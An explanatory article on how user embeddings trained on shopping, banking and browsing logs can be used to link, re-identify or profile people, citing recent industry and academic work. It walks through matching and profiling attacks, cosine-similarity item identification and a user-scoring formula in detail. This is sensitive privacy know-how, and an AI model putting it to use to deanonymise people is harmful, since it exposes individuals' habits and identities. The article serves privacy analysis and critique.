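# Re-identifying people from user embeddings trained on behaviour logs

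## What a user embedding is and what re-identifying someone from it means

A user embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that summarises what one person has done on a website, in an app or with a payment card. A trained model called an encoder produces it from a behaviour log, a time-ordered record of that person's actions, such as clicks, purchases or page visits. Companies compute embeddings so that other systems can use them without rereading the log. People with similar habits get embeddings that are close together, which is useful for both recommendation and fraud detection.

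The vector doesn't contain a name, but someone may still be able to link it to other data or re-identify the person behind it. Linking means establishing that two records or embeddings belong to the same person, whoever that is. Re-identification means tying a record or embedding to a known person. Many papers use "re-identification" for both, so a reported "re-identification rate" often measures only linking.

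### From a log to a vector

Ana is an invented shopper. The shop's database replaces her name with a pseudonym, a random label. One Tuesday evening in March she searches for a cot, looks at two, and pays 84 euros for a cot mattress. The shop stores each action as a row with a timestamp and a few fields, such as the event type, product category and price.

These rows must be converted into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, before the encoder can process them. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the financial company Revolut does this for banking events, and the same scheme can be applied to Ana's shopping. Every field is split into a key, a value and a time. The key ("price") is one of about 60 tokens. A number such as 84 euros is assigned to a percentile bucket, a common category has its own token, and free text is broken into word pieces. Time is encoded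 both as the distance from the last event in the log and as the hour, weekday and day of the month, so Ana's habit of shopping on Tuesday evenings is explicit in the input.

Next, the encoder looks up a vector for each token. In PRAGMA, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) condenses the tokens of each event separately into one vector. A second transformer takes the event vectors in order, along with a summary of slower-moving facts such as the customer's plan and region, and outputs a single vector for the whole record. This vector is the user embedding, and it has between 192 and 1,024 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

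Simpler encoders exist, and they make it easier to see what the numbers hold. Suppose the encoder only averages the vectors of the products a person bought. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a paper from Amazon, show that the embedding **u** is then approximately a weighted sum:

**u** ≈ w₁**d**₁ + w₂**d**₂ + … + w_K**d**_K

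Each **d** is the typical vector for one pattern of behaviour, such as "new parent" or "gardener", and each w is the share of the user's activity that fits that pattern. If six in ten of Ana's purchases are for a baby and four are for the garden, her embedding is close to 0.6 × "new parent" + 0.4 × "gardener". The derivation applies to encoders that average. For transformers it is only a plausibility argument, but it worked reasonably well in a test on synthetic shoppers, where Kozaczuk and colleagues recovered 73 of the 75 patterns they had planted.

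Engineers do not tell the encoder which habits to keep. That follows from the training task, and most of the recent models use one of three:

- In next-event prediction, the model reads a log up to some point and has to pick out what the user did next.
- In masked training, the engineers hide some of the tokens and the model fills them in from the rest.
- Contrastive training pulls embeddings of chosen pairs together and pushes all others apart, which bears directly on linking when both halves of a pair come from the same person.

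PRAGMA uses masking. For *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) trained about 600 models to predict the next event in a log of retail searches, views, clicks and purchases. The payment platform Alipay uses the contrastive task. Its encoder turns the earlier part of a user's log into a vector, and training pulls that vector towards a description of what the same user did later (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*).

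### Who trains such models, and who sees the vectors

The Alipay study is the largest of these by number of people. Dou and colleagues varied the training data between 100 million and 2 billion users, with 30 to 270 days of activity each and a median of about six events a day. The embeddings are used for advertising, risk control, recommendation, and finding target audiences described in ordinary language. In *Query as Anchor*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built Alipay embeddings from 90 days of bills, navigation paths, search queries, app lists and use of the small programs that run inside the app, and tested them in the live system.

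Payment companies have done the same. Revolut trained PRAGMA on 24 billion events from 26 million user records in 111 countries, and this single pre-trained model now supports six tasks, including credit scoring and fraud detection. The paper calls the histories both "pseudonymised" and "fully anonymised", which data protection law treats as different things. Visa has published at least two such models. It trained *TransactionGPT* (2025) on billions of transactions, and *TREASURE* (2025) supplies ready-made user and merchant embeddings that beat purpose-trained ones at recommending merchants by 104% on average. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-month online experiment at Ant International in which a payment model of about 7 billion parameters cut the loss rate by 37.88% against the comparison system. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business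 cash flow, also includes the Brazilian bank Nubank and the fraud-detection firm Featurespace among the companies doing this, and Brüel Gabrielsson includes Stripe and J.P. Morgan.

At the AI Engineer conference (2025), Yesu Feng explained that Netflix had been building a new model for each use, largely from scratch. Partly to reduce maintenance, it asked whether it could learn user representations once, centrally. In advertising, *LFM4Ads* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Tencent's model. *Progressive Alignment of Recommender Foundation Model through Multi-Phase Post-Training* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a large-scale example of one model passing its user representations to many recommendation settings. Such models don't have to be large; the one Choi and colleagues tested on live traffic at the comics platform NAVER Webtoon has about 7 million parameters.

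When user embeddings are reused, more people handle them, starting inside the company. At Pinterest, several downstream domains use the same pre-trained user embeddings, according to *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025). The music service described in *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (2024) keeps its vector space stable so that downstream teams can work independently and retrain only once every few months. As a side effect, a vector saved in spring should remain comparable with one from summer.

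Partners and vendors may be the next to receive user embeddings. *Is the future agentic?* (Hann, 2026) describes Agentic Audiences, a proposed advertising standard under which companies would exchange embeddings of 256 to 1,024 dimensions. It had few production deployments in March 2026, but software for it exists. Prebid's *Agentic Audiences Real-Time Data Module* reads an embedding from storage in the visitor's browser and copies it, with a label for the model that produced it, into the bid request, the message that offers an advertising slot to potential buyers. Prebid's instructions on consent settings also mention an "embedding provider", so the company that computes the embedding need not be the one that runs the website.

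The last possible reader is an intruder after a breach. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) is about brain scans, but its description of the attacker also applies well to behaviour logs. Its analysis is the same whether the vectors were released intentionally or leaked. What the attacker can do depends on what else they hold. Anyone with two vectors from the same encoder can compare them immediately. Comparing a vector with an outside log requires running that log through the encoder, which is easy for many employees but probably hard for most outsiders, unless the company has published the model.

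### Four harms

Linking is the least demanding form of re-identification. Ana returns in April without logging in, and the shop gives her a new pseudonym. If the vector for the new session is closer to her March vector than to anyone else's, whoever holds both can join the two histories. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* tested a similar idea on raw logs by splitting ten consecutive hours of a person's browsing into halves and comparing a behavioural fingerprint from each. The fingerprint stayed the same in 60% to 90% of cases, depending on its length. This was an easy test because the two five-hour periods were adjacent, and it did not involve finding anyone's name.

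Re-identification makes the same comparison, using reference data with a name attached. Suppose Ana reviews products on a public site under her own name. Someone who matches those reviews to her embedding knows it is hers, and can link her to whatever else the embedding or the log behind it reveals. The historical starting point is the Netflix Prize, a contest for which Netflix released 500,000 subscribers' film ratings without their names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) compared these ratings with those on the public Internet Movie Database and identified the Netflix records of known users, which also revealed their apparent political preferences.

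An attacker can also infer an attribute without finding out whose vector it is. Kozaczuk and colleagues computed embeddings from the purchases of about 5,000 American consumers, split each embedding into its component patterns, and had a language model name the patterns from example shoppers' histories. They could then type a query such as "new parent" and rank everyone by how well they fitted it. For the two life events they tested, becoming a parent and moving house, people at the top of the ranking were on average 5.3 times as likely to have reported the event as a random member of the group. This is enough for targeting, though far from certainty about any one person. The researchers warn that anyone who holds the embeddings and the example histories could use the method this way. They also point out that a company could use the named patterns to find and remove the sensitive ones.

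The fourth harm is reconstruction, which means recovering some or all of the log from the vector. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), a study of recommender systems, lists reconstruction among the standard attacks on embeddings and demonstrates a related one, identifying the item that an exposed item vector represents. The study also found that leaks about items can lead to the re-identification of users. How much of a log can be recovered must depend heavily on the encoder. The Amazon embeddings compress counts for 1,864 product categories into 128 numbers with a nearly linear projection, and someone who had that projection could reverse it to get a rough table of what Ana buys. The table would lack dates and order because the counts don't include them.

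### How an attack finds its target

Auxiliary data is everything the attacker already knows about the target from elsewhere, and attacks differ in how they use it. A matching attack finds a person through facts that appear in both the dataset and the auxiliary data. For example, a colleague who knows that Ana bought a cot mattress on 12 March and a climbing rose two days later can look for a record with both. The Netflix attack was a matching attack. The 2024 review *Anonymization* explains that the attack scored how similar two records were and gave rare items more weight, because an obscure film narrows down who the viewer is more than a blockbuster does.

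A profiling attack identifies a person through habits learned from a different time period, so none of the individual facts need to recur. For household electricity use, *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (2024) assumes that a household's pattern is unusual enough among other households and regular enough over time. The paper describes how profiling and matching together can defeat a common precaution, giving everyone a new pseudonym at intervals. Profiling links the records under successive pseudonyms into one long record, and matching can then link that record to a named person. Profiling can also use habits other than consumption. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* uses the stable shape of a person's network of contacts, and picks the match by measuring the distance to each candidate on a list.

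Dou and colleagues complain that daily routines and repeated habits fill most of a behaviour log, so extra data soon stops improving predictions, but this repetition is useful to someone trying to recognise the same person a year later. A user embedding keeps these routines, although it blurs single purchases and so seems better suited to profiling people than to matching them.

Results also depend on the group of people the attacker searches. The usual score is rank-1 accuracy, the share of targets for whom the closest candidate is the right person. In *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), a study of app-use logs, it was about 22% in two cohorts and 15% in a larger one. Some of that drop may come from the number of candidates, though the cohorts could differ in other ways. Bajar and colleagues reached 99% with brain scans from 69 people in a closed-world test, meaning that another scan of the same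 person was always among the candidates. In an open-world test, the target may be absent, in which case the closest candidate is someone else.

An attacker in an open world therefore needs a threshold, and must make no guess when no candidate clears it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) write that the difficulty depends on the number of candidates and the prior probability that the target is among them. Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000. Among 68 strangers, a false match would almost never occur. Among 100 million, the bottom of Alipay's range, about 10,000 strangers would pass, and the target, if present, would be mixed in with them.

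Three terms describe limits that a company or a law can impose:

- k-anonymity is the property that every released record is shared by at least k people. Ana's embedding, with hundreds of decimal numbers, would fail at k = 2 unless the company first rounded it or merged it with others.
- Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, set by a number epsilon, on how much one person's data can change an output. Adding or removing Ana's data may multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 for an epsilon of 0.1 and about 22,000 for an epsilon of 10.
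- Purpose limitation is the legal rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, a rule that matters a good deal for a vector whose selling point is reuse.

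## The view that embeddings protect the people they describe

Some people who build and trade user embeddings regard the encoder as a privacy measure. Someone who holds only Ana's vector sees a list of numbers instead of a readable log of what she bought and when.

### The case for protection

Babaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020), researchers at the Russian bank Sberbank, made the argument most directly. In *Event sequence metric learning*, they wrote that embedding is "a one-way transformation", so "it is impossible to restore exact event sequence from its representation". They concluded that embeddings give end users "better privacy and data security" than raw event data, without making the models that use them perform worse. They didn't test the privacy claim. They measured how well the embeddings predict things about customers, but didn't try to reconstruct a log from them.

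The group later retitled the paper and dropped most of the claim. The version of *CoLES* (Babaev, Ovsov and colleagues, 2020) presented at a database conference in 2022 no longer mentions a one-way transformation. It keeps only a remark that embeddings allow companies to share data "possibly with privacy guarantees depending on used method". The bank's publicity made a stronger claim. Sber released a software library for training such encoders, and the resulting embedding "will feature no personal data at all", according to FX News Group's *Sberbank opens access to software library PyTorch Life Stream*.

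The advertising industry makes a similar case for Agentic Audiences, the proposed standard for exchanging embeddings. *Agentic Audiences in OpenRTB*, a specification from IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical standards body, states, "Embeddings encode semantic meaning without exposing raw user data." PPC Land's *LiveRamp donates User Context Protocol to IAB Tech Lab for agentic advertising* (2025) adds that each vector condenses thousands of data points. It also reports that planned safeguards include encryption and a rule that no participant should learn the identity of users outside its own dataset.

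The small size of the vector supports this view. In the CoLES version, Babaev and colleagues had about 400 card transactions per customer, each with fields such as date, amount, currency, country and type of merchant. They note that a vector of 256 numbers takes up a kilobyte, and that rounding each number to one of 16 values shrinks it to 128 bytes without much loss in performance. That is 1,024 bits, or about two and a half bits per transaction, enough to distinguish roughly six possibilities. This is too little information to recover 400 arbitrary transactions exactly.

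The vector also contains no name or account number, which helps Ana if a stranger finds the vector without any other records. This helps her less inside the bank, because Sberbank recalculates embeddings as new transactions arrive and so must keep track of which vector belongs to which customer.

Finally, a vector means little without its encoder, which most outsiders don't have. IAB Tech Lab warns that similarity is only meaningful between vectors from the same model. This is probably the best practical one of these arguments, but it holds only while the encoder stays private.

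### Turning a vector back into a log

The claim that embeddings are one-way is right in the narrow sense that an attacker can't tell from Ana's vector exactly which log produced it, because many different logs lead to the same vector. But an attacker rarely needs the exact sequence, and a rough list of what she buys could do plenty of harm. Cryptographers also reserve the term "one-way" for functions that resist every practical attempt to find any matching input, and nobody has shown that an encoder does this.

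How much of the log an embedding preserves depends on how the encoder was trained. Five years after the one-way claim, Klenitskiy, Fatkulin and colleagues (2025), from Sber's own AI laboratory, trained an encoder to make the log recoverable. In *Encode Me If You Can*, their paper for a competition organised by the company Synerise, they compressed up to 128 shop events into a vector of 512 numbers. They trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the events in order, with the type, category, price bracket, product, page and week of each. They chose this task as the most direct way to preserve as much information as possible.

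It also produced their best single model. Its scores on three prediction tasks totalled 2.40, compared with 2.26 for each of two models trained to predict the next event, though those models were smaller. A company that wants useful vectors may therefore end up with ones that are easier to invert.

Klenitskiy and colleagues report no reconstruction accuracy, so we don't know how much of a log an attacker could recover. During training, their decoder was given the true earlier events at every step, which an attacker with only a vector would not have. The encoder also keeps just the 5,000 most common products and the 5,000 most common pages, out of more than a million products and 12 million pages, and labels everything else "rare", so the vector doesn't record which obscure product a customer bought, the detail that would identify them in a matching attack.

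In the closest recent result, *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025), researchers recovered prompts from the outputs of recommenders built on large language models. The prompts included users' preference histories and sensitive attributes, and the researchers describe the fidelity as high across two domains and two recommendation models. But they worked from model outputs, not stored embeddings, and recovered the histories as passages of text. No published work seems to have measured how well a behaviour log can be reconstructed from a stored user embedding.

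### Inferring attributes and membership

The evidence on attribute inference is much firmer, because companies measure how well their vectors predict facts such as age or gender and count a high score as a success. In the same paper as the one-way claim, Babaev and colleagues used a standard classifier on their finished vectors to put 63.9% of card holders in the correct one of four age groups. Given a randomly chosen woman and man, a similar classifier would correctly tell which was which about 87% of the time. The encoder was trained without age or gender labels.

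For comparison, nearly 1,000 hand-made statistics computed from the raw transactions gave 62.6% on age and almost the same result on gender. Replacing the log with a vector therefore hid no measurable information about age or gender. The Amazon researchers' 2026 search for new parents and people moving house is a more recent example, and it didn't need a classifier trained on known cases.

Embeddings can also expose relationships. Sberbank embedded companies from their payments and used pairs of embeddings to predict whether two firms belonged to the same holding group. A model using the embeddings ranked a true pair above a false one 97% of the time, compared with 92% for one using the bank's hand-made features.

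In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether someone's data was used to train a model. Models tend to behave slightly differently on records they were trained on, for instance by being more confident, so the attacker computes a score from that behaviour and applies a threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys such attacks and distinguishes those on a user's whole history from those on a single interaction. A single interaction can be more sensitive, since buying a medical item reveals more than having used a shop.

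Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on recommenders, according to He and colleagues, who explain why the signals are hard to interpret. Two people with similar tastes get similar recommendations even if only one of them was in the training data, and popular items appear on everyone's list. The attackers in their account mostly see recommendations or model updates. It is unclear how well membership inference would work from a user embedding alone.

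Whether membership attacks fail may not matter much for most of the people concerned. Sberbank trained its encoder for individuals on 5 million customers, then computed embeddings from all its transaction data, which covered more than 90 million cards. Many people with a vector were probably never in the training set, so evidence that membership attacks fail would not show what their vectors reveal.

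### From item vectors to people

In *Encoded but Exposed*, Linda Beková and Rodrigo Alves of the Czech Technical University in Prague tested the related assumption that a vector hides what it describes because people can't read it. They note that companies often share embeddings with outside service providers. The vectors in their experiments represent films and books rather than people.

Suppose a streaming service runs each film's plot summary through a public language model and reveals only the resulting vectors. The attacker gathers a catalogue of films from elsewhere, runs each title or summary through the same model, and compares the results with a leaked vector by cosine similarity:

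cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker guesses the film with the highest similarity.

Beková and Alves tried this with six public encoders on popular films from MovieLens and books from GoodReads. A language model wrote the attacker's descriptions, so that a match would reflect shared meaning rather than copied text. Their measure, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the correct item's place in the ranking. A score of 1 means the right item always came first, and 0.5 means it was roughly second. These are the scores for one encoder, MiniLM-L6, with 5,000 candidates, where random guessing would score about 0.002:

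| Text behind the leaked vector | What the attacker has | Films | Books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title and description | Title | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Title and description | Separate description | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Description only | Title | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Description only | Separate description | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Obfuscated description | Title | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Obfuscated description | Separate description | 0.33 | 0.36 |

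The title attack on description-only vectors scored 0.86 with 5,000 candidate films and 0.91 with 1,000, only a modest difference. All of these tests were closed-world, meaning that the right film was always among the candidates. This was true even in the setting that the paper calls "open", which adds films the service doesn't carry to the attacker's catalogue.

The obfuscated descriptions were an attempt at a defence. A language model made them by rewriting the originals to keep the general plot but remove titles, actors, directors and franchise names. The defence nearly defeated an attacker who had only film titles, but it worked less well against one who had descriptions. It also made the recommender's rating predictions worse.

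Beková and Alves also considered an attacker who doesn't know which encoder produced the vectors. For each candidate encoder, they trained a small network to compress and restore that encoder's vectors, then ran the leaked vectors through every network. The network trained on the true encoder's output always restored the leaked vectors with the least error. This weakens the argument from secrecy for companies that use a public text model, but it would not give an outsider a bank's private encoder.

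The step from items to people starts with a table of ratings in which each user has a pseudonym and each film appears only as a vector. The attacker knows a few of Ana's ratings, say five stars for one film and two for another. For each known film j with rating y, the attacker looks at the items that a candidate user u also rated y and keeps the highest similarity to j. Adding these up gives the candidate's score:

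score(u) = Σ₍ⱼ,ᵧ₎ max { S(i, j) : u gave item i the rating y }

Here S(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the leaked vector of item i and the attacker's own vector for film j. The attacker guesses the candidate with the highest score and, if the guess is correct, gets the rest of Ana's ratings. In the MovieLens experiment, the correct user rose quickly in the ranking as the number of known ratings grew. Obfuscation reduced this effect substantially only when the attacker had nothing but titles. The paper plots these user-level results as curves without giving numbers, so the success rate is hard to state precisely.

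This is essentially the Netflix attack with an extra step to work out which film is which. It needs the table of individual ratings and uses no user embeddings, so it is weak evidence about them. It applies more directly to datasets in which vectors replace the readable fields, such as the Synerise competition data. That dataset covered page visits by 18 million users, with web addresses in coded form and product names and search queries supplied as rounded language-model embeddings. The attack might well fail there, because of the rounding and because an attacker would first have to work out the encoder.

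### Why a one-way encoder can still link people

Suppose that all of these attacks failed. Someone might still be able to link Ana's sessions, because linking only compares vectors and doesn't require inverting any of them. With f for the encoder and d for the distance between two vectors, the condition is:

d( f(Ana, March), f(Ana, April) ) < d( f(Ana, March), f(other, April) ) for every other customer

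Suppose an encoder keeps only the share of Ana's purchases that falls in each hour of the week. Nobody could rebuild her log from the resulting vector, because it contains no products, prices or dates. But if her routine holds, her March and April logs will give nearly the same vector. Discarding detail may even make the two months easier to link, since much of that detail changes from month to month.

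Online advertising already depends on one-way functions to link records about the same person. A hash function turns an email address into a string of characters that nobody can convert back by calculation. The same address always gives the same string, so two companies can find their shared customers by comparing strings. IAB Tech Lab lists "hashed identifiers" among the inputs to its identity embeddings, which are meant to represent "who the user is". AdExchanger (2025) described the protocol as "a way to identify users or agents without disclosing raw data".

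The small size of an embedding doesn't by itself prevent re-identification either. A vector of 1,024 bits is too small to hold 400 transactions, but only 33 bits are needed to give every person alive a different number. Whether an encoder uses that capacity to distinguish people depends on its training, and Babaev and colleagues trained theirs so that "the distance between embeddings of the same person is small".

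## The view that a user embedding works as an identifier

The opposing view is based on how engineers train the encoder. If training rewards similar vectors for the same person and different vectors for different people, the encoder is suited to exactly the comparison that linking requires, and it matters little that the vectors contain no names. A face-recognition system also reduces each face to a list of numbers and recognises people by comparing the lists.

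Some encoders fit this description closely. Others only learn to predict events, and the evidence on how much identity those carry is thinner.

### How CoLES learns to tell customers apart

Babaev and colleagues at Sberbank presented their method, CoLES (contrastive learning for event sequences), in the paper where they called embeddings one-way. They borrowed the idea from systems that recognise faces and voices. They cite FaceNet, which turns a photograph of a face into 128 numbers, and one of the loss functions they tried comes from a paper on "person re-identification", the computer-vision term for recognising the same person in different camera images.

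Face recognition needs photographs that someone has labelled by person. A bank has the equivalent already, because every transaction belongs to a customer. Babaev and colleagues observed that people's transactions are periodic and repetitive, so two pieces of Ana's log can serve as two photographs of Ana. Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of customers. One of the experiments used 64.
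2. Take several random slices of each customer's log, keeping the events in order. With five slices per customer, the batch has 320 slices, which averaged 90 transactions each.
3. Run every slice through the encoder to get 320 vectors.
4. Treat slices of the same log as positive pairs and slices of different logs as negative pairs. Each of Ana's slices has 4 positive partners and 315 negative ones.
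5. Keep only the most confusing negative pairs, those in which a stranger's vector is close to Ana's.
6. Adjust the encoder so that positive pairs move closer together and the confusing strangers move away.

A more recent account by Proshian, Severin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Clients*, takes two slices per customer and keeps the five nearest strangers. For two vectors **u** and **v**, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is:

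L = Y · d(**u**, **v**)² + (1 − Y) · max{0, ρ − d(**u**, **v**)}²

Y is 1 if both slices come from the same customer and 0 if they don't, d is the distance between the vectors, and ρ is a margin that the engineers choose. If two of Ana's slices are 0.2 apart, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, and it reaches zero only when the distance does. If the margin is 0.5 and another customer's slice is 0.4 from one of Ana's, the penalty is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01. At a distance of 0.7 the penalty is zero, so training doesn't push that pair further apart.

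*Uniting contrastive and generative learning for event sequences models* (Yugay and Zaytsev, 2024) describes the objective of CoLES as "distinguishing between different users". The bank already knows whose account is whose, but it trains the model to distinguish customers because the habits that set Ana apart also help to predict her age, her gender or whether she will leave the bank.

Making the recognition task harder improved those predictions. When Babaev and colleagues replaced randomly chosen strangers with the most confusing ones, the chance of correctly telling a random woman from a random man rose from about 83% to 87%. Proshian and colleagues found that plain CoLES beat four other training methods, including a GPT-style model, on all three banking datasets. The largest dataset covered a million clients of one bank and 530 million operations over nine months. *Looking around you*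 (2025) and *MLEM* (2024) also use CoLES as their contrastive method because of its results. Banks therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to train encoders that recognise people.

To match most pairs of slices from the same log, the encoder has to use something about the customer's behaviour that persists over time. Two random slices can overlap, and the encoder could match those by their shared transactions without learning to recognise the customer. But customers in the age-prediction data had about 880 transactions each on average. With slices of 90, only about one pair in five would overlap, by a rough calculation, and the rest would come from separate stretches of time.

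### The same reward as in an identification attack

Published attacks that identify people from their behaviour use a triplet loss, as FaceNet does. Each training example has three vectors. For Ana, these could be an anchor **a** from her March log, a positive **p** from her April log, and a negative **n** from someone else's April log. With a margin m, the loss is:

L = max{0, d(**a**, **p**) − d(**a**, **n**) + m}

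The loss is zero when the stranger's vector is at least m further from Ana's March vector than her April vector is. Apart from the margin, this is the condition given earlier for linking Ana's two months.

The CoLES loss is slightly stricter than the triplet loss. If it is zero for every pair, Ana's two vectors coincide, so d(**a**, **p**) = 0, and every stranger's vector is at least ρ away, so d(**a**, **n**) ≥ ρ. With m set to ρ, the triplet loss is max{0, 0 − d(**a**, **n**) + ρ}, which is also zero. An encoder that did the bank's task perfectly would therefore also do the attacker's task perfectly.

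The reverse isn't true, because the triplet loss only compares distances. Ana's vectors can be far apart as long as other people's vectors are further away. That is enough for an attacker who searches for the nearest candidate. But in an open world, where one threshold has to work for everybody, the fixed scale that CoLES encourages could be more convenient.

No real encoder reaches zero loss, so this argument shows what the training rewards, not how well the trained encoder works. The practical difference between the two losses does look small. Babaev and colleagues also trained their encoder with a triplet loss, and that version put 61.0% of card holders in the right age group, compared with 63.9% for the contrastive loss. The gap on gender was under two points.

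They also suspected that getting better at telling customers apart doesn't always make the vectors more useful for other tasks. If they are right, a company could use an encoder that is less than the best at recognising customers without losing much performance on those tasks. Their paper didn't test how well the encoder recognises a customer.

### Matching a browsing history's past to its future

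Vernier, Arisoy and colleagues (2026), in *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web*, apply the same principle to advertising. They work at Teads, which bids for ad slots across many publishers' websites. On the open web, usually no account links a person's visits, so one person leaves several disconnected browsing records. Teads also has a history only for users who have opted in.

Each event in a history records the publisher, the advertiser, and whether the user saw an advertisement, clicked on it or then did what the advertiser wanted, such as buying something. During training, the engineers split each history at a random point into a past and a future. The same encoder turns both into vectors, and it is trained to match each past to the same user's future among the 1,024 in the batch.

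The score for a match is the cosine similarity s between the two vectors. Teads divides it by a temperature τ of 0.04 and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

weight of the right match = exp(s⁺/τ) / [exp(s⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the user's own past and future, and each sₖ is the similarity to another user's vector. The loss is −log(weight), which approaches zero as the weight approaches 1. This is the standard form, whereas the paper's printed formula leaves the correct match out of the denominator, so its loss can be negative.

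Suppose the vector for the first half of Ana's history has a similarity of 0.8 to her own second half, and of 0.5 and 0.3 to those of two strangers:

| Candidate | Similarity | Similarity ÷ 0.04 | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's second half | 0.8 | 20 | 99.94% |
| First stranger | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.06% |
| Second stranger | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.0004% |

The low temperature makes the weights this lopsided. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give Ana only 43%. A low temperature also focuses training on the strangers most similar to her, much as CoLES does by keeping the most confusing pairs.

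Training uses far more than three candidates. Each of the 1,023 other users in the batch contributes both halves of a history, so there are 2,046 wrong candidates. If all of them had a similarity of 0.5 to Ana's first half, the weight on her second half would drop to about 47%. To bring the weight back to 99%, training would have to lower those similarities to about 0.31. Training on such large batches therefore favours vectors that are quite specific to one person.

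The paper reports an average contrastive loss of 1.64 after training. This corresponds to a typical weight on the right match of about 19% with the standard formula, or about 16% with the formula printed in the paper, compared with 0.05% for guessing. Those weights seem high for such short histories, since the encoder reads at most 16 events from each half.

But the 19% is a weight used in training, and it doesn't mean that the encoder picks the right person 19% of the time. The two halves are also consecutive parts of the same browsing record, so a single advertising campaign that targeted Ana during both might be enough to match them, even if the encoder hasn't learned any of her lasting habits. And because every positive pair comes from within one record, the encoder isn't trained to connect Ana's phone with her laptop.

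Vernier and colleagues improved the encoder with an automated search in which Claude Opus 4.7 proposed changes to the training code. The first stage of the search kept changes that lowered the training loss. Most of that loss came from the task of matching people to their own histories, so the search selected for better matching, although it wasn't set up to produce a better identifier. In the final comparison, the contrastive loss had fallen from 2.19 to 1.64, which under the standard formula raises the typical weight on the right match from about 11% to 19%.

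The encoder that Teads deployed then went through a second round of training, to predict clicks, which may have weakened whatever it had learned about individuals. Some of what it learned in the first round evidently survived, because skipping that round reduced the main measure of click prediction by 14.6%. But the first round included a masked task as well as matching, so the drop can't be attributed to matching alone.

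In use, the system keeps up to 16 recent events for seven days. For each advertising slot, it computes a vector and sends it to the bidding software. For people who have opted out, the vector reflects only the current request, so there is no history to link. Vernier and colleagues report better click prediction and cheaper clicks but no re-identification test, although their training task gives a good reason to run one.

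### Encoders that only predict events

Many commercial encoders, including Revolut's, are trained only to predict or fill in events, not to compare one person with another. Their vectors very likely still contain some information about identity. If Ana shops on Tuesday evenings, a vector that keeps this habit will predict her next visit better than one that loses it. Information about what she happens to be doing this week also improves predictions, but it helps much less in recognising her next year.

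Yugay and Zaytsev found a difference of this kind in bank data, though they didn't measure identity. On four datasets, CoLES was better than their masked method at classifying customers as a whole, for example by gender, while the masked method was better at predicting the type of the next transaction.

The most direct measurements come from *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (Mahmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study used home sensor data, including movement, steps, sleep and medication, from 57 people who lived alone and 44 shared households, with records of up to 2.7 years. It compared encoders trained contrastively on pairs from the same person, encoders trained to predict the next behaviour, and encoders trained to fill in masked data.

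To measure identity, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its vectors to say which participant each one came from. This is called an identity probe. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time in both groups. In one run, which left out the data on time in bed, the probe was right this often:

| Training task | Living alone, 30-day record | Living alone, full record | Households, 30-day record | Households, full record |
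| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive, same person | 47% | 74% | 62% | 83% |
| Predicting what comes next | 50% | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| Filling in masked data | 43% | 43% | 57% | 53% |

User embeddings can reveal a good deal about who someone is even if nobody trained the encoder to tell people apart. With 30-day records, people were slightly easier to re-identify from the predictive encoder's embeddings than from the contrastive encoder's. The contrastive encoder's embeddings were more identifying only with the full record, where its training pairs could be much further apart in time. When Mahmood and colleagues kept the pairs close together in time, the figure for people living alone rose only to 56%.

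In another experiment they gave the encoder the full record throughout and varied only the time between the paired observations used in training. For people living alone, the probe was right 59% of the time with pairs 10 days apart, 69% with pairs averaging 90 days apart, and 84% with pairs averaging 240 days apart. In a finer-grained version, accuracy barely changed until the pairs could come from anywhere in the record, so the increase may not be gradual.

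Much of the identifying information was in the data before any training. The probe named 61% of the people living alone from the raw sensor data, and 34% from the output of an encoder of the same design with random, untrained weights. An encoder cannot add information about a person that its input lacks, so the 84% reached with contrastive training means that identity had become easier for a simple classifier to find. For an attacker who compares vectors by distance, that matters almost as much as whether the information is there.

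The second dataset came from the phones of 199 people, so a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time. The training task made a much larger difference here than in the first dataset. The probe identified the right person in 78% of cases from the contrastive vectors, 16% from the masked ones and 8.5% from those of an untrained encoder. Mahmood and colleagues report no identity figure for the predictive encoder on this dataset. The results from the two datasets suggest that prediction and masking leave some identifying information in the vectors, and that the amount varies a lot with the data.

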